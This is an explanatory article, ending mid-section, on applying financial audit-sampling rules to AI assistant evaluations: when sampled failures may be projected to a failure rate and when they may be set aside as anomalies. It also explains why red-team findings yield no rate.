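# When a failure found in an AI audit can be projected to a rate, and when it can be set aside as an anomaly

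## The audit rule: project the error, prove it an anomaly, or do not project it

Audit sampling means testing some of the items in a set of records to reach a conclusion about all of them. A company may issue a million invoices in a year, of which its auditor examines a few hundred. If some of those are wrong, the auditor has to decide what they imply about the rest. Ordinarily the auditor projects the errors, which means using the errors in the sample to estimate those in the whole set. International standards allow a narrow exception for an anomaly, an error that the auditor can show is unrepresentative of errors in the set. They also rule out projection where the auditor picked items because they looked suspicious.

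Someone testing an AI system may read a sample of a chatbot's conversations, find a few bad ones and have to tell a customer or a regulator how often the chatbot fails. The developer may reply that one of the failures was a fluke. Or the failures may have come from a red team, a group of testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and it is not obvious that such failures support any failure rate at all. Financial auditors have long had written rules on such questions, though the rules were designed for invoices.

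In a hypothetical example, a customer-service assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. An auditor reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and finds 4 in which the assistant broke the rule under test, for instance by promising a refund that the company does not offer. Four in 400 is 1%, which projects to 10,000 conversations a month, so each failure in the sample represents 2,500 in the month's total. Before the test, the auditor had set 2% as the highest acceptable failure rate.

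The auditors' vocabulary carries over to this case fairly directly.

| Term | In a financial audit | In the test of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as a year's invoices | The month's 1,000,000 conversations |
| Sampling unit | One item of the population, such as one invoice | One conversation |
| Misstatement | A wrong amount | A failure that the auditor measures as an amount, such as the value of a wrongly promised refund |
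| Deviation | A control that did not operate as prescribed, such as a payment without the required approval | A failure that the auditor simply counts: an output or action that breaks the criterion under test |
| Tolerable rate | The highest deviation rate the auditor will accept, set before testing | 2% |
| Stratum | A defined part of the population that the auditor samples or examines separately | The conversations in one language, say |
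| Targeted selection | Choosing items because they seem likely to be wrong | Red-teaming, or a search of the logs for suspicious conversations |

### Why auditors accept a sample at all

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor weighs the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong decision based on a sample could do. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor must examine everything, but it usually does, so auditors sample.

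A sample can lead the auditor to approve a population whose true error exceeds what is tolerable, an incorrect approval, or to reject one that is acceptable. The PCAOB treats an incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency, because the auditor will ordinarily do more work and discover the mistake. An incorrect approval tends to end the inquiry. To keep the risk of incorrect approval low, auditors who use statistics calculate an upper bound, the highest population rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence. For 4 failures in 400, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.3%. The best estimate of the assistant's failure rate is 1%, half the tolerable rate, but the auditor cannot rule out that the true rate exceeds the tolerable rate.

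All of that is sampling risk. Non-sampling risk covers all other sources of error, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to notice a visible error. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Similarly, a company that has a second AI model grade all 1,000,000 conversations has no sampling risk, but grading mistakes can still make its figure wrong.

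### ISA 530, step by step

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), including ISA 530 on sampling. National bodies adopt them, sometimes with changes. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025). Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, uses the same wording for the requirements in paragraphs 6 to 15. Paragraphs with plain numbers contain what an auditor must do, and those with an A before the number contain explanation.

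Before drawing a sample, the auditor considers the purpose of the test and the characteristics of the population (paragraph 6), which includes deciding exactly what will count as an error. The FRC edition illustrates this with an auditor who writes to customers to confirm what they owe (A6). One customer paid just before the confirmation date, and the money reached the company shortly after it. The two figures differ, but the auditor does not count this as a misstatement. A payment posted to the wrong customer's account may not count either, since the total owed is unaffected, although it may matter a good deal for the assessment of fraud. Auditors of AI systems face many borderline cases like these. An auditor who settles them only after seeing the four failures can easily lower the count by deciding that some were not errors.

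The auditor also needs evidence that the population is complete (A5). If the assistant's logs omit conversations that crashed halfway, a sample from the logs supports a conclusion only about the logged conversations.

Projection depends on paragraph 8, which requires the auditor to select items so that each sampling unit has a chance of selection. In statistical sampling that chance is a known probability. In non-statistical sampling the auditor relies on judgment, but still has to avoid bias by choosing items typical of the population (A12). The chances need not be equal. In value-weighted selection, which the FRC edition describes in an appendix, the auditor treats each unit of money as a sampling unit, so a £10,000 balance is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a £100 one. AI testers use a similar method called importance sampling, in which they draw likely failures more often,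 with known probabilities, and then reweight the results to estimate the true rate.

Next the auditor tests every item in the sample. If the test does not apply to an item, the auditor replaces that item with another (A14). For example, a properly voided cheque cannot be used to test whether someone authorised payment. If the test applies but the auditor cannot carry out either the test or a suitable alternative, perhaps because a document is lost, paragraph 11 requires the auditor to treat the item as an error. In the assistant's audit, a sampled conversation with a missing transcript would therefore count as a fifth failure and raise the estimate to 1.25%.

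#### Cause and common features

After finding errors, the auditor must investigate their nature and cause and consider what they mean for the test and the rest of the audit (paragraph 12). If many of the errors share a feature, such as a type of transaction, location, product line or period of time, the auditor may decide to identify every item in the population with that feature and extend the testing to those items (A17). Such errors may also be intentional and may point to fraud (A17).

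A company that finds a common feature among the errors will often want to argue for containment, meaning that the error is real and may have happened many times, but only within a defined part of the population. A17 provides for further testing in this case, but it does not permit the auditor to drop the errors from the projection. The FRC edition's appendix on strata is just as strict. The auditor projects results from a sample within one stratum to that stratum only, considers the risk in the other strata separately, and combines the projections from all strata into one total.

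Even if the assistant's failures are contained in one language, the estimate may change little. Suppose that all 4 failures occurred in Portuguese, which accounts for 5% of the traffic, or 50,000 conversations in the month and 20 in the sample. Four failures in 20 is 20%, and 20% of 50,000 is 10,000, the same estimate as before. The auditor has learned where the failures probably are, which helps whoever has to fix them. Twenty conversations are very few, so the sensible next step is the one in A17, to read many more in Portuguese. The 380 sampled conversations in other languages contained no failures, which is evidence about those languages but not proof that the assistant never fails in them.

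#### The anomaly exception

Isolation is the practice of leaving an error out of the projection to the whole population. Containment and the anomaly exception are both forms of it. ISA 530 defines an anomaly as a misstatement or deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of those in the population. Paragraph 13 allows the exception only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must obtain a high degree of certainty that the error is unrepresentative, by performing additional audit procedures that provide sufficient evidence that the error does not affect the rest of the population.

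The second demand is harder to meet because it concerns the items outside the sample. Suppose the company traces one of the assistant's failures to a test record that an engineer had left in the live database. That explanation may well be true, but it covers only one conversation and doesn't show whether the same problem affected any of the 999,600 unread ones. Finding the cause meets the requirement of paragraph 12. To satisfy paragraph 13, the auditor would also have to search the month's logs for other conversations that drew on the same record, look for other leftover records, and obtain evidence that the problem did not affect the rest of the month.

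A plausible explanation is weak evidence that an error is an anomaly, because nearly every error has some particular cause. A random sample will usually contain errors whose causes look unique, because each represents other errors that the sample did not include.

The auditor may leave a proven anomaly out of the projection, but must still consider its effect in addition to the projection if the company has not corrected it (A19). The auditor's best estimate of misstatement is the projected amount plus the anomalous amount (A22). If the auditor of the assistant established that one of the 4 failures was an anomaly, the other 3 would project to 7,500 conversations and the anomaly would add 1 instead of 2,500, for a total of 7,501. A19 and A22 deal with wrong amounts, so applying them to a count of failures is an extension, though a natural one.

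#### Amounts and rates

Paragraph 14 requires auditors to project the misstatements they find in tests of details, which are tests of the amounts in the accounts. Projection is meant to give the auditor a broad view of the scale of misstatement, and the FRC edition adds that the result may not be precise enough to determine an amount for the company to record (A18). Similarly, an estimate of 10,000 failed conversations does not identify which customers the company owes an apology.

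Projection is simpler for tests of controls, where the auditor counts the times a control did not operate as prescribed. The deviation rate in the sample is also the projected rate for the population, so no separate calculation is necessary (A20). Most pass/fail tests of AI systems resemble this case. An evaluator who draws prompts at random from a defined population and reports that a model failed 1% of them has already made a projection, even if the report doesn't call it one. Removing a failure from the numerator therefore changes the claim about the population. Under paragraph 13, which covers deviations as well as misstatements, the evaluator would need the evidence described above to remove it.

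Some AI tests do measure amounts. If the 4 bad conversations contained a total of $200 in wrongly promised refunds, the projection would be $500,000 a month. That figure depends heavily on the size of those 4 refunds, while the 1% rate does not. A failure may also involve no wrong amount at all. A payment that lacks the required approval may still be proper, as the PCAOB observes, so the auditor ordinarily expects fewer misstatements than deviations. Similarly, an assistant that skips an identity check has failed the test even if the customer was who they claimed to be.

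Last, the auditor compares the projected misstatement plus any anomalous misstatement with the tolerable amount. If the total is higher, the sample does not give the auditor a reasonable basis for a conclusion about the population. The closer the total is to the tolerable amount, the more likely the actual misstatement exceeds that amount (A22). The auditor may then ask management to investigate the errors, look for more and make corrections, or may change the remaining work, for example by enlarging the sample or testing a different control (A23). For the assistant, with an estimate of 1% and an upper bound of 2.3%, a larger random sample would be the obvious choice.

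### Errors that the auditor went looking for

Everything so far assumes that the auditor sampled. ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, lists two other ways of choosing what to test. One is to examine every item in the whole population or in one stratum. This may make sense when there are a few items of large value, or when an information system repeats the same calculation so that checking every item takes little effort. The other is to select specific items, such as those that exceed a certain value, are suspicious, unusual or prone to risk, or have a history of error.

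Auditors routinely select specific items, which is often efficient. But this is not audit sampling, so the results "cannot be projected to the entire population", according to paragraph A66 of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated September 2025)* (2025). Older references to this rule give a different paragraph number. The same wording appeared at A55 in the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015). New Zealand's current edition, the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), has its guidance on selecting items at A63 to A67, as the British one does.

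Suppose the auditor searches the assistant's logs for angry replies about refunds, reads 50 of the resulting conversations and finds 20 failures. The 40% failure rate describes the search results, and the auditor cannot apply it to the whole month because the search favoured conversations that were likely to have gone wrong.

Under paragraph A66, a test of items the auditor chose for a reason also provides no audit evidence about the rest of the population, whether the results are good or bad. If the auditor had read the 50 angry conversations and found nothing wrong, they could not have concluded that the other 999,950 were sound. Similarly, a red team that finds no failures has shown only that its own attempts failed. This may be worth knowing, particularly if the team was skilled and had plenty of time, but it does not provide a failure rate.

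Each of the 20 failures still counts, but only as one failure. When an auditor has examined some items in full and sampled the others, PCAOB rules require the auditor to project the sample's misstatements to the items it came from, then add the misstatements from the items examined in full. Those items are not part of the sampled population, so no misstatement is counted twice. A developer can report red-team findings the same way, as a list of known failures next to a failure rate from a random sample, provided that nobody divides the number of known failures by the number of red-team attempts and presents the result as that rate.

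### The US rule for listed companies

Under the PCAOB standard, which applies to audits of periods ended on or after June 25, 1983, the auditor should project the results of the sample to the items from which it was drawn. In the standard's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, for a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor divides $3,000 by one twentieth, the fraction of the population sampled, and projects an overstatement of $60,000. Other methods are also acceptable. An auditor who has divided the items into groups projects the results for each group separately and adds them up, much as under ISA 530.

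AS 2315 never uses the word "anomaly", and no paragraph allows an auditor to leave an error out of the projection because its cause was unusual. The auditor does have to consider whether an error came from fraud or a slip, and from misunderstood instructions or carelessness, but the PCAOB asks for this in addition to an evaluation of how frequent and how large the errors are. Looking into causes can therefore make a finding more serious, as when an apparent slip turns out to be fraud, but it cannot reduce the number of errors counted. A developer audited under this rule could not get one of the 4 failures left out of the projection by calling it a fluke. It could still argue that the conversation did not meet the agreed criterion for failure, which the auditor can check against the transcript.

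The difference matters less in practice if international auditors apply the words "extremely rare" strictly. An auditor who accepts an anomaly only once in a career would get nearly the same results under either regime.

For tests of controls, the two standards agree that the deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate in the population. The PCAOB's AS 2315 is more concrete about the margin an auditor should leave. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items has no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. The 95% upper bounds support both conclusions, at 4.9% for no deviations and about 10% for two. The assistant's result resembles the case with two deviations, because its estimated rate is comfortably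 below the limit but its upper bound is not.

### The 2026 drafts

On August 5, 2026, the IAASB (2026) published proposed revisions of three standards: ISA 330 on the auditor's responses to assessed risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. Comments are due by December 15, 2026. ISA 530, the standard on sampling, is not one of the three, and the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), updated in October, lists no project to revise it. According to AUASB (2025) minutes, sampling was among the matters for the IAASB's December 2025 meeting, together with inventories and external confirmations. The work plan that the IAASB (2026) updated in March 2026 includes a project on inventories and external confirmations, under ISA 501 and ISA 505, but none on sampling.

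Since the rule on selected items is in ISA 500, the draft could change it. The IAASB's (2025) agenda for its December 2025 meeting includes a paper on "Selecting Items for Testing". However, the Australian board's summary, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), lists no change to the rule among the key amendments, though it may leave out smaller changes of wording. The key amendments concern the quality of information. Auditors now have to consider the relevance and reliability of the information they use as evidence. Under the proposals, they would have to evaluate it, with attention to attributes such as accuracy, completeness and authenticity.

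One proposal for ISA 330 could give deviation rates more weight, because it would let auditors respond to some risks with tests of controls alone, without testing amounts. The risk could not be a significant one, its inherent risk could not be near the top of the scale, and the controls would have to reduce it to an acceptably low level. The draft also has new guidance on whether emerging technologies make automated controls operate less consistently.

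The IAASB is aiming for final standards in the fourth quarter of 2027. The AUASB says they would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, or roughly mid-2029.

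## What the mathematics says about leaving an error out

ISA 530 makes the anomaly exception very hard to use. A developer could fairly object that if one of the assistant's 4 failures came from a freak event, projecting it to 2,500 conversations seems to exaggerate the problem. Accounting researchers have debated this since 1986, when two of them used the example of balls in an urn to argue against isolating errors, which means leaving them out of the projection. Others replied that leaving an error out can make an estimate more accurate. In 2004 a group of Dutch mathematicians calculated how often an auditor who isolates errors would approve accounts that contain too many errors.

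### A red cube among red balls

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo (1986), in *Sample error characteristics and projection of error to audit populations*, imagined an urn of N balls, in which black balls are correct items and red balls are errors. An auditor draws n balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and counts r red ones. The obvious estimate of the number of red balls in the urn, N × r/n, is the maximum likelihood estimate, the number that makes the observed sample most probable. It is also unbiased, which means it is right on average.

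Now suppose that the sample consists of r red balls, n − r − 1 black balls and one red cube. The cube is an error, but of a kind that appears nowhere else in the sample. The auditor can count it like any other red item, which gives this estimate of the errors in the urn:

N(r + 1)/n

Or the auditor can isolate the cube by counting it once, taking it out of both the urn and the sample, and projecting only the red balls:

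1 + (N − 1)r/(n − 1)

For the assistant, N is 1,000,000, n is 400 and r is 3. Projecting everything gives 10,000 failures a month, and isolating the cube gives about 7,520. (The ISA 530 method gave 7,501, because it divides the 3 remaining failures by 400 and this formula divides them by 399.)

The isolating formula is correct only under the strong assumption that the cube is the only oddity in the urn. The 1 at the front stands for the cube, and the rest of the formula treats the other N − 1 items as either red balls or black balls. It has no term for red cones, red discs or any other shape that the auditor did not draw.

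Suppose instead that the urn holds 7,500 red balls and 2,500 other red objects, each with a unique shape. A sample of 400 will contain, on average, three red balls and one odd shape. The auditor can truthfully say that nothing else in the urn looks like any odd shape drawn. But an auditor who isolates these objects every time will estimate, on average, about 7,500 errors when there are 10,000.

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo thought that auditors can seldom rule out other unusual errors, because "no two errors are truly identical". That applies at least as well to chatbots. Each of the assistant's 4 failures involved a different customer, a different question and a different wrong answer, so any of them could be called unique. A large majority of the auditors in the 1986 study favoured isolating errors that appeared unique.

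Burgstahler and Jiambalvo also had the more philosophical objection that any audit sample, whether evaluated with statistics or judgment, rests on the assumption that the items are alike enough for some to be informative about the rest. An auditor who isolates the cube drops this assumption only for the item they would rather not project. They still rely on it for the black balls, because the clean items in the sample are their only reason to think that most of the urn is clean.

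#### Estimating the shapes nobody has drawn

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is a standard way to estimate how much of a population belongs to kinds that a sample missed, and so how likely the next item drawn is to be of a new kind. It is the fraction of sampled items whose kind appears exactly once in the sample. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out the estimate and its guarantees to apply them to facts that appear only once in a model's training data.

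An auditor can apply it to the assistant by counting all the acceptable conversations as one kind, the three similar failures as another, and the odd failure as a third. Only one of the 400 conversations is then the sole example of its kind, so an estimated 0.25% of conversations, or 2,500 a month, are of kinds the auditor hasn't seen. All of those would be failures, because the acceptable conversations all belong to a kind already seen. Isolating the odd failure removes the same 2,500 from the projection.

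On average, this estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or 0.25 percentage points here. For a single sample of 400, the guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows an error of about 26 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too large to give a useful bound. One odd failure therefore does not prove that 2,500 others exist, but the natural estimate after seeing one is that there are more, whereas treating the failure as isolated assumes there are none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same reasoning to machine-learning systems in use, and extends it from conditions missing from a sample to those with too few examples to support a reliable answer.

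### When leaving an error out improves the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers (1997) based their reply on this point. They compared estimates by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Leaving out errors known not to recur biases the estimate downward, but it also makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, because the estimate no longer rises when one of those rare errors is drawn. Using simulation, Wheeler and colleagues found conditions in which the lower variance outweighs the bias, and reported that these depend on sample size and error frequency.

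Let q be the share of recurring errors in the population, u the share of odd ones, and n the sample size, with q and u both small. Projecting all the errors gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of about (q + u)/n. Leaving out the odd errors reduces the variance to about q/n but makes the estimate too low by u on average, so its mean squared error is about q/n + u². This is the better estimate roughly when u² is smaller than u/n, or u is smaller than 1/n. The auditor should therefore leave odd errors out only if a sample of n items would contain fewer than one of them on average.

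For the assistant, 1/n is 0.25%, so isolation improves the estimate if the month contains fewer than about 2,500 odd failures. The improvement is small. If recurring failures make up 0.75% of conversations, isolation lowers the mean squared error by at most about 7%. The loss can be much larger if odd failures are more common than the auditor believes. With 10,000 in the month, isolation makes the mean squared error more than two and a half times as large.

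The auditor also can't tell from the sample which case applies. Someone who finds one odd failure in 400 has a best estimate for u of one in 400, which is exactly the break-even point, and a 95% upper bound of about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. Evidence that the odd failures are rare enough has to come from outside the sample. Wheeler and colleagues allow for this in their reply, because they consider errors *known* not to recur and conclude only that isolation is appropriate "under specific conditions".

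Mean squared error is also an odd measure for an auditor to use, because it penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. The isolating estimate is too low by construction, which makes an incorrect approval more likely.

The same three researchers had a better argument in an earlier paper, *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994). They distinguish a unique error, which resembles no other, from an error for which the auditor has "containment information", which indicates whether the error is limited to a well-defined part of the items outside the sample. For example, a mistake in calculating overtime may be very common among payroll items but impossible in an invoice for bricks. In the urn, this is like knowing that cubes lie only in the top layer, so the auditor can search only that layer for them. This seems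 much more defensible than calling an error a fluke, and it is the practice that the Dutch mathematicians examined.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit's problem

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, had long disagreed with the audit departments of several ministries about whether auditors may isolate and correct errors. Its staff took the question to a week-long workshop where mathematicians work on problems from outside academia. Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues wrote up the result in 2004 in *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*.

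In one example, an auditor samples 100 individual euros from an account of €1,000,000, so each stands for €10,000. The highest acceptable error is 4%, or €40,000. The auditor finds one error and calculates an upper bound on the account's total error from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are rare. At 95% confidence, the bound is €10,000 multiplied by 3 if the sample contains no errors, by 4.75 if it contains one and by 6.3 if it contains two. One error therefore gives €47,500, which is over the limit, so the auditor cannot approve the account.

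But the error is in a personnel item, and only personnel items can contain errors of this type. The auditor now divides the account into two strata.

| | Materials | Personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | €800,000 | €200,000 |
| Euros sampled | 80 | 20 |
| Errors in the sample | 0 | 1 |
| What the auditor does next | Calculates an upper bound | Examines every item |
| Result | At most €30,000 | Exactly €5,000 |

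The auditor searches the personnel stratum exhaustively and finds no other errors. The two results add up to €35,000, which is under the limit, so the auditor approves the account. If the auditor could also correct the personnel error, the total would fall to €30,000.

Hendriks and colleagues objected to this procedure, even though the auditor in the example knows the personnel error to the euro, because it gives an account whose true error is above the limit two chances to pass. The sample may contain no errors, which has a probability of at most 5% for such an account. Or it may contain errors in a pattern that lets the auditor isolate them and bring the bound under the limit. The probability of passing the second way adds to the first, so the mathematicians regarded it as settled that the procedure could exceed its stated 5% risk, and set out to find by how much.

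#### Where the 5% holds

It does hold when the auditor fixes the strata before drawing the sample, cannot correct any errors, and uses the smallest sample that could lead to approval. For a limit of 4%, that sample is 75 euros, because an error-free sample of 75 has an upper bound of 3/75, or 4%. The bound for the error-free strata then uses up the whole limit, so any known error in another stratum takes the total over it, and the account can pass only if the entire sample is error-free.

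For two strata with error rates p1 and p2 and samples of n1 and n2, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p1)^n1 × (1 − p2)^n2. Hendriks and colleagues show that this is never larger than (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall error rate, so an uneven distribution of errors only makes approval less likely. They also show that (1 − p)^n is at most e^(−np). When the true error rate equals the limit, np is 3, and this bound is just under 0.05.

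With two strata fixed in advance, the risk also stays below 5% for samples of up to 150, twice the minimum size. This covers the sample of 100 in the €1,000,000 account. The approval at €35,000 would have been sound if the auditor had separated personnel from materials before sampling and would have considered no other division. The same calculation is unsafe if the auditor chose the division after discovering that the error was in personnel.

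#### Where it breaks

The risk grows with the number of strata to isolate. Hendriks and colleagues took an account with a true error of 5%, above the 4% limit, spread evenly over all the strata. The sample was about 120 euros, enough for an ordinary audit to approve an account after finding one error. The auditor examined every stratum where the sample contained an error but could not correct anything, so every approval was incorrect.

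| Number of strata | Euros sampled | Probability of incorrect approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 119 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.089 |
| 14 | 126 | 0.363 |
| 17 | 119 | 0.591 |
| 19 | 133 | 0.468 |

The figures rise steeply overall, but they fluctuate because each stratum must contribute a whole number of sampled euros. With 17 strata, the auditor approves a bad account more than half the time.

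If the account is worth €1,000,000, the true error is €50,000, or about €2,940 in each of the 17 strata. The bound for the clean strata is about €25,200, which is €14,800 below the €40,000 limit. The known errors from five strata fit within that €14,800, so the auditor can find errors in five strata, examine all five completely, and still approve the account.

The upper bound of €25,200 is wrong for the other 12 strata, which contain about €35,300 of error. The bound is valid for items the auditor chose without looking at the results, but these strata were chosen because their samples came out clean. At an error rate of 5%, a stratum with only 7 sampled euros has a 70% chance of looking clean by luck.

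Hendriks and colleagues then considered the extreme case, in which the auditor treats every error as unique, so that each item is in effect its own stratum. For an account of €1,000,000 with 1,000 such strata and a sample of 100, the auditor is nearly certain to approve the account at any true error rate up to 11%, almost three times the limit. The probability of approval drops below 5% only when the error rate passes 24.4%.

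At an error rate of 11%, the sample contains about 11 errors. An ordinary Poisson bound would be about €182,000. If the auditor isolates all 11 errors, they add up the bad euros in those items, about €1,210, and treat the other 89 sampled euros as a clean sample from the rest of the account. The bound is then about €34,500, and the account passes.

This auditor has described each error truthfully. Each one is confined to its own item, which the auditor has examined in full. But the auditor has no evidence that the unsampled items are free of unusual errors of their own. The same difficulty arose with the cones and discs, and paragraph 13 of ISA 530 requires the missing evidence.

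#### When the auditor can correct the errors

In the Dutch model, correcting errors makes the smallest sample unsafe, even though it reduces the total error. Hendriks and colleagues set the true error just high enough that the account would still be over the limit after the auditor had corrected one whole stratum. If all the errors in the sample fall in one stratum, the auditor corrects that stratum, has no known errors left, and approves the account. With about 100 sampled euros, the probability of incorrect approval ranged from 0.031 to 0.072. With the minimum of 75, it was 0.11 to 0.18 for accounts with 3 to 19 strata.

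AI developers often fix the failure that an auditor found and ask for a new result that excludes it. The fix may improve the assistant, but the auditor's sample still provides no more information about the failures it missed. Removing the repaired failure from the count treats those missed failures as if someone had repaired them too.

### Why it matters when the auditor draws the strata

Hendriks and colleagues point out that an auditor who chooses strata after seeing the errors can find a suitable stratum for every error and, with some ingenuity, a small one. An error in a smaller stratum adds less to the total.

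An auditor can wrongly set failures aside as an anomaly without acting in bad faith. Suppose an auditor describes each of the assistant's conversations by 20 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it took place in the morning or concerned a delivery, and each feature applies to half the conversations. Four failures unrelated to these features have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing on a given feature, all yes or all no, and about a 93% chance of agreeing on at least one of the 20. An auditor who looks for a common feature is therefore very likely to find one, and can sincerely conclude that the problem is confined to, for example, morning conversations.

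In *Statistical Audit*, Kloosterman and Broeze describe a debate about how auditors who have sampled several parts of an account should reach one conclusion. In 1984, Neter, Kim and Graham proposed pooling all the findings. In 1998, Steele and Van Batenburg objected that pooling discards information, and offered a method for evaluating the parts separately. They allowed this only if errors in one part cannot occur in another. To limit incorrect approvals, they argued, the auditor must presume that the parts are alike unless the auditor can demonstrate that they differ.

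Under that rule, a developer whose assistant failed 4 times in Portuguese would have to show that the cause cannot operate in Spanish. Finding no Spanish failures in the sample would not be enough, because the default assumption is that the cause can operate in both languages. We would need experiments on the causes of a language model's failures to find out whether anyone can show this.

### What the Dutch model leaves out

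Hendriks and colleagues had a week to work on the problem and were unsure how well their model matched common practice. They assumed that strata exist from the start and that the errors reveal them, because they could not find a tractable way to describe an auditor who draws strata in good faith after seeing the errors. They calculated results for several cases, including the extreme one in which every error is unique. They also treated each euro as entirely right or entirely wrong. Auditors use the Stringer bound for partial errors, but Hendriks and colleagues believed that similar examples would make it fail too.

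The most important assumption for interpreting the numbers is that errors are spread evenly over the strata. In the case with 17 strata, this makes every claim that an error is confined to one part of the account false. If all the errors were in one stratum, an auditor who examined that stratum in full would find them all and reach the right answer. The figure of 0.591 is therefore the auditor's risk in one unfavourable case where the errors are not contained. It does not estimate how often isolation misleads real auditors, and nobody knows how common such cases are.

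The model is also generous in assuming that the auditor examines every item in a stratum that contains an error. An auditor who sets an error aside because the explanation sounds convincing checks much less, and so has less evidence for leaving it out.

The paper ended by suggesting that the standard-setters reconsider what ISA 530 said about isolation and correction. They did revise the standard, but they kept the exception. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), which its staff wrote to explain the new text, the board turned existing guidance on anomalies into explicit requirements because it thought auditors might otherwise inappropriately dismiss errors as anomalies. Some commenters on the draft called the phrases "extremely rare circumstances" and "high degree of certainty" excessive, but the board kept both.

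The IAASB did delete one sentence of the draft, which said that the smaller the sample, the harder it is to establish that an error is an anomaly. It worried that auditors would infer that a larger sample makes an anomaly easier to explain away. The Dutch results suggest that this worry was reasonable. When errors are not correctable, isolating them does no harm at the minimum sample size, because there is no room under the limit. A larger sample creates that room, and an auditor can use it up by isolating errors.

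### Setting aside one failure in 400

The assistant's audit has the same structure as the €1,000,000 account. With 4 failures in 400, the Poisson upper bound is 9.15/400, or about 2.29%, which is over the 2% limit. With 3 failures, it is 7.75/400, or about 1.94%, which is under. Isolating one failure therefore changes the audit's result from fail to pass, and the single conversation the auditor adds back makes no visible difference.

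The effect of isolating a failure on the risk of incorrect approval depends on how the auditor would have treated other samples. Without isolation, the auditor passes the assistant if the sample contains 3 failures or fewer. An auditor who will always isolate one failure when it makes the difference is in effect allowing up to 4, and one who will isolate two is allowing up to 5. If the true failure rate is exactly 2%, a sample of 400 contains 8 failures on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each result.

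| Isolations allowed | Most failures that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4% | 43% |
| One | 4 | 10% | 63% |
| Two | 5 | 19% | 79% |

Setting aside one error as an anomaly more than doubles the risk, and setting aside a second nearly doubles it again. These figures assume that the developer can always produce an explanation that the auditor accepts. If the developer can do so only half the time, setting aside one error raises the risk to about 7% instead of 10%.

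The auditor wanted an assistant with a failure rate of 2% or more to have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor may set aside one failure as an anomaly, that guarantee holds only for failure rates of 2.29% or more, and if two, only for rates of 2.63% or more. An auditor who allows this has in effect raised the tolerable rate without telling the people who rely on the audit.

The developer's best argument for isolating failures is in the last column of the table. An assistant that fails in only 1% of conversations, half the tolerable rate, has a 57% chance of failing this audit if the auditor allows no isolations. Its developer would have good reason to consider that unfair, and isolating two failures would raise the chance of passing from 43% to 79%.

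A larger sample would do the same without the extra risk, but the auditor would have to read 600 more conversations. If the auditor had planned to read 1,000, up to 12 failures would keep the upper bound below 2%. The assistant with a 1% failure rate would again pass about 79% of the time, but one with a 2% failure rate would pass about 4% of the time, compared with 19% under two isolations.

Planning the larger sample is better than extending the small one. An auditor who has already found 4 failures in 400 conversations could read another 58 and, if all were acceptable, report an upper bound just under 2% on the failure rate. But extending the sample also gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of incorrect approval from about 4% to 6%. Isolation raises that risk a good deal more.

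Containment can be tested in the same way. Suppose the auditor decided before sampling to treat Portuguese as a separate stratum, found all 4 failures there, and then read all 50,000 of the month's Portuguese conversations. If 5,000 were failures, the auditor would add an upper bound of 7,500 for the other languages, where 380 sampled conversations contained none. The total of 12,500, or 1.25%, is within the limit. If the auditor uses this procedure whenever the ordinary test fails, the risk of incorrect approval is about 8% at worst. The worst case is an assistant with 12,500 failures in Portuguese and 7,500 in other languages, when the sample happens to include none of the 7,500.

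So containment raises the risk above 5% even when the auditor chooses the language in advance and examines every conversation in it. An auditor who plans to use containment can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for the first test. That doesn't work if the auditor picks the language afterwards, because there is no way to count how many other divisions would have seemed just as convincing.

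## When a failure gives a rate, and why one found by searching does not

Every projection for the assistant so far depends on the auditor having drawn the conversations at random. Many of the failures that developers and auditors argue about come from red teams, customer complaints or searches of the logs instead. To turn a failure into a rate, an auditor needs four things:

- a defined population of inputs for the rate to describe
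- a known chance of selection for each unit in that population
- a system that stays the same between the test and its use
- reliable grading, or at least grading with known error rates

Drawing a random sample from the month's logs defines the population and makes the chances of selection known. The developer could still change the model a week later, or the auditor could misread a transcript.

### A rate of what?

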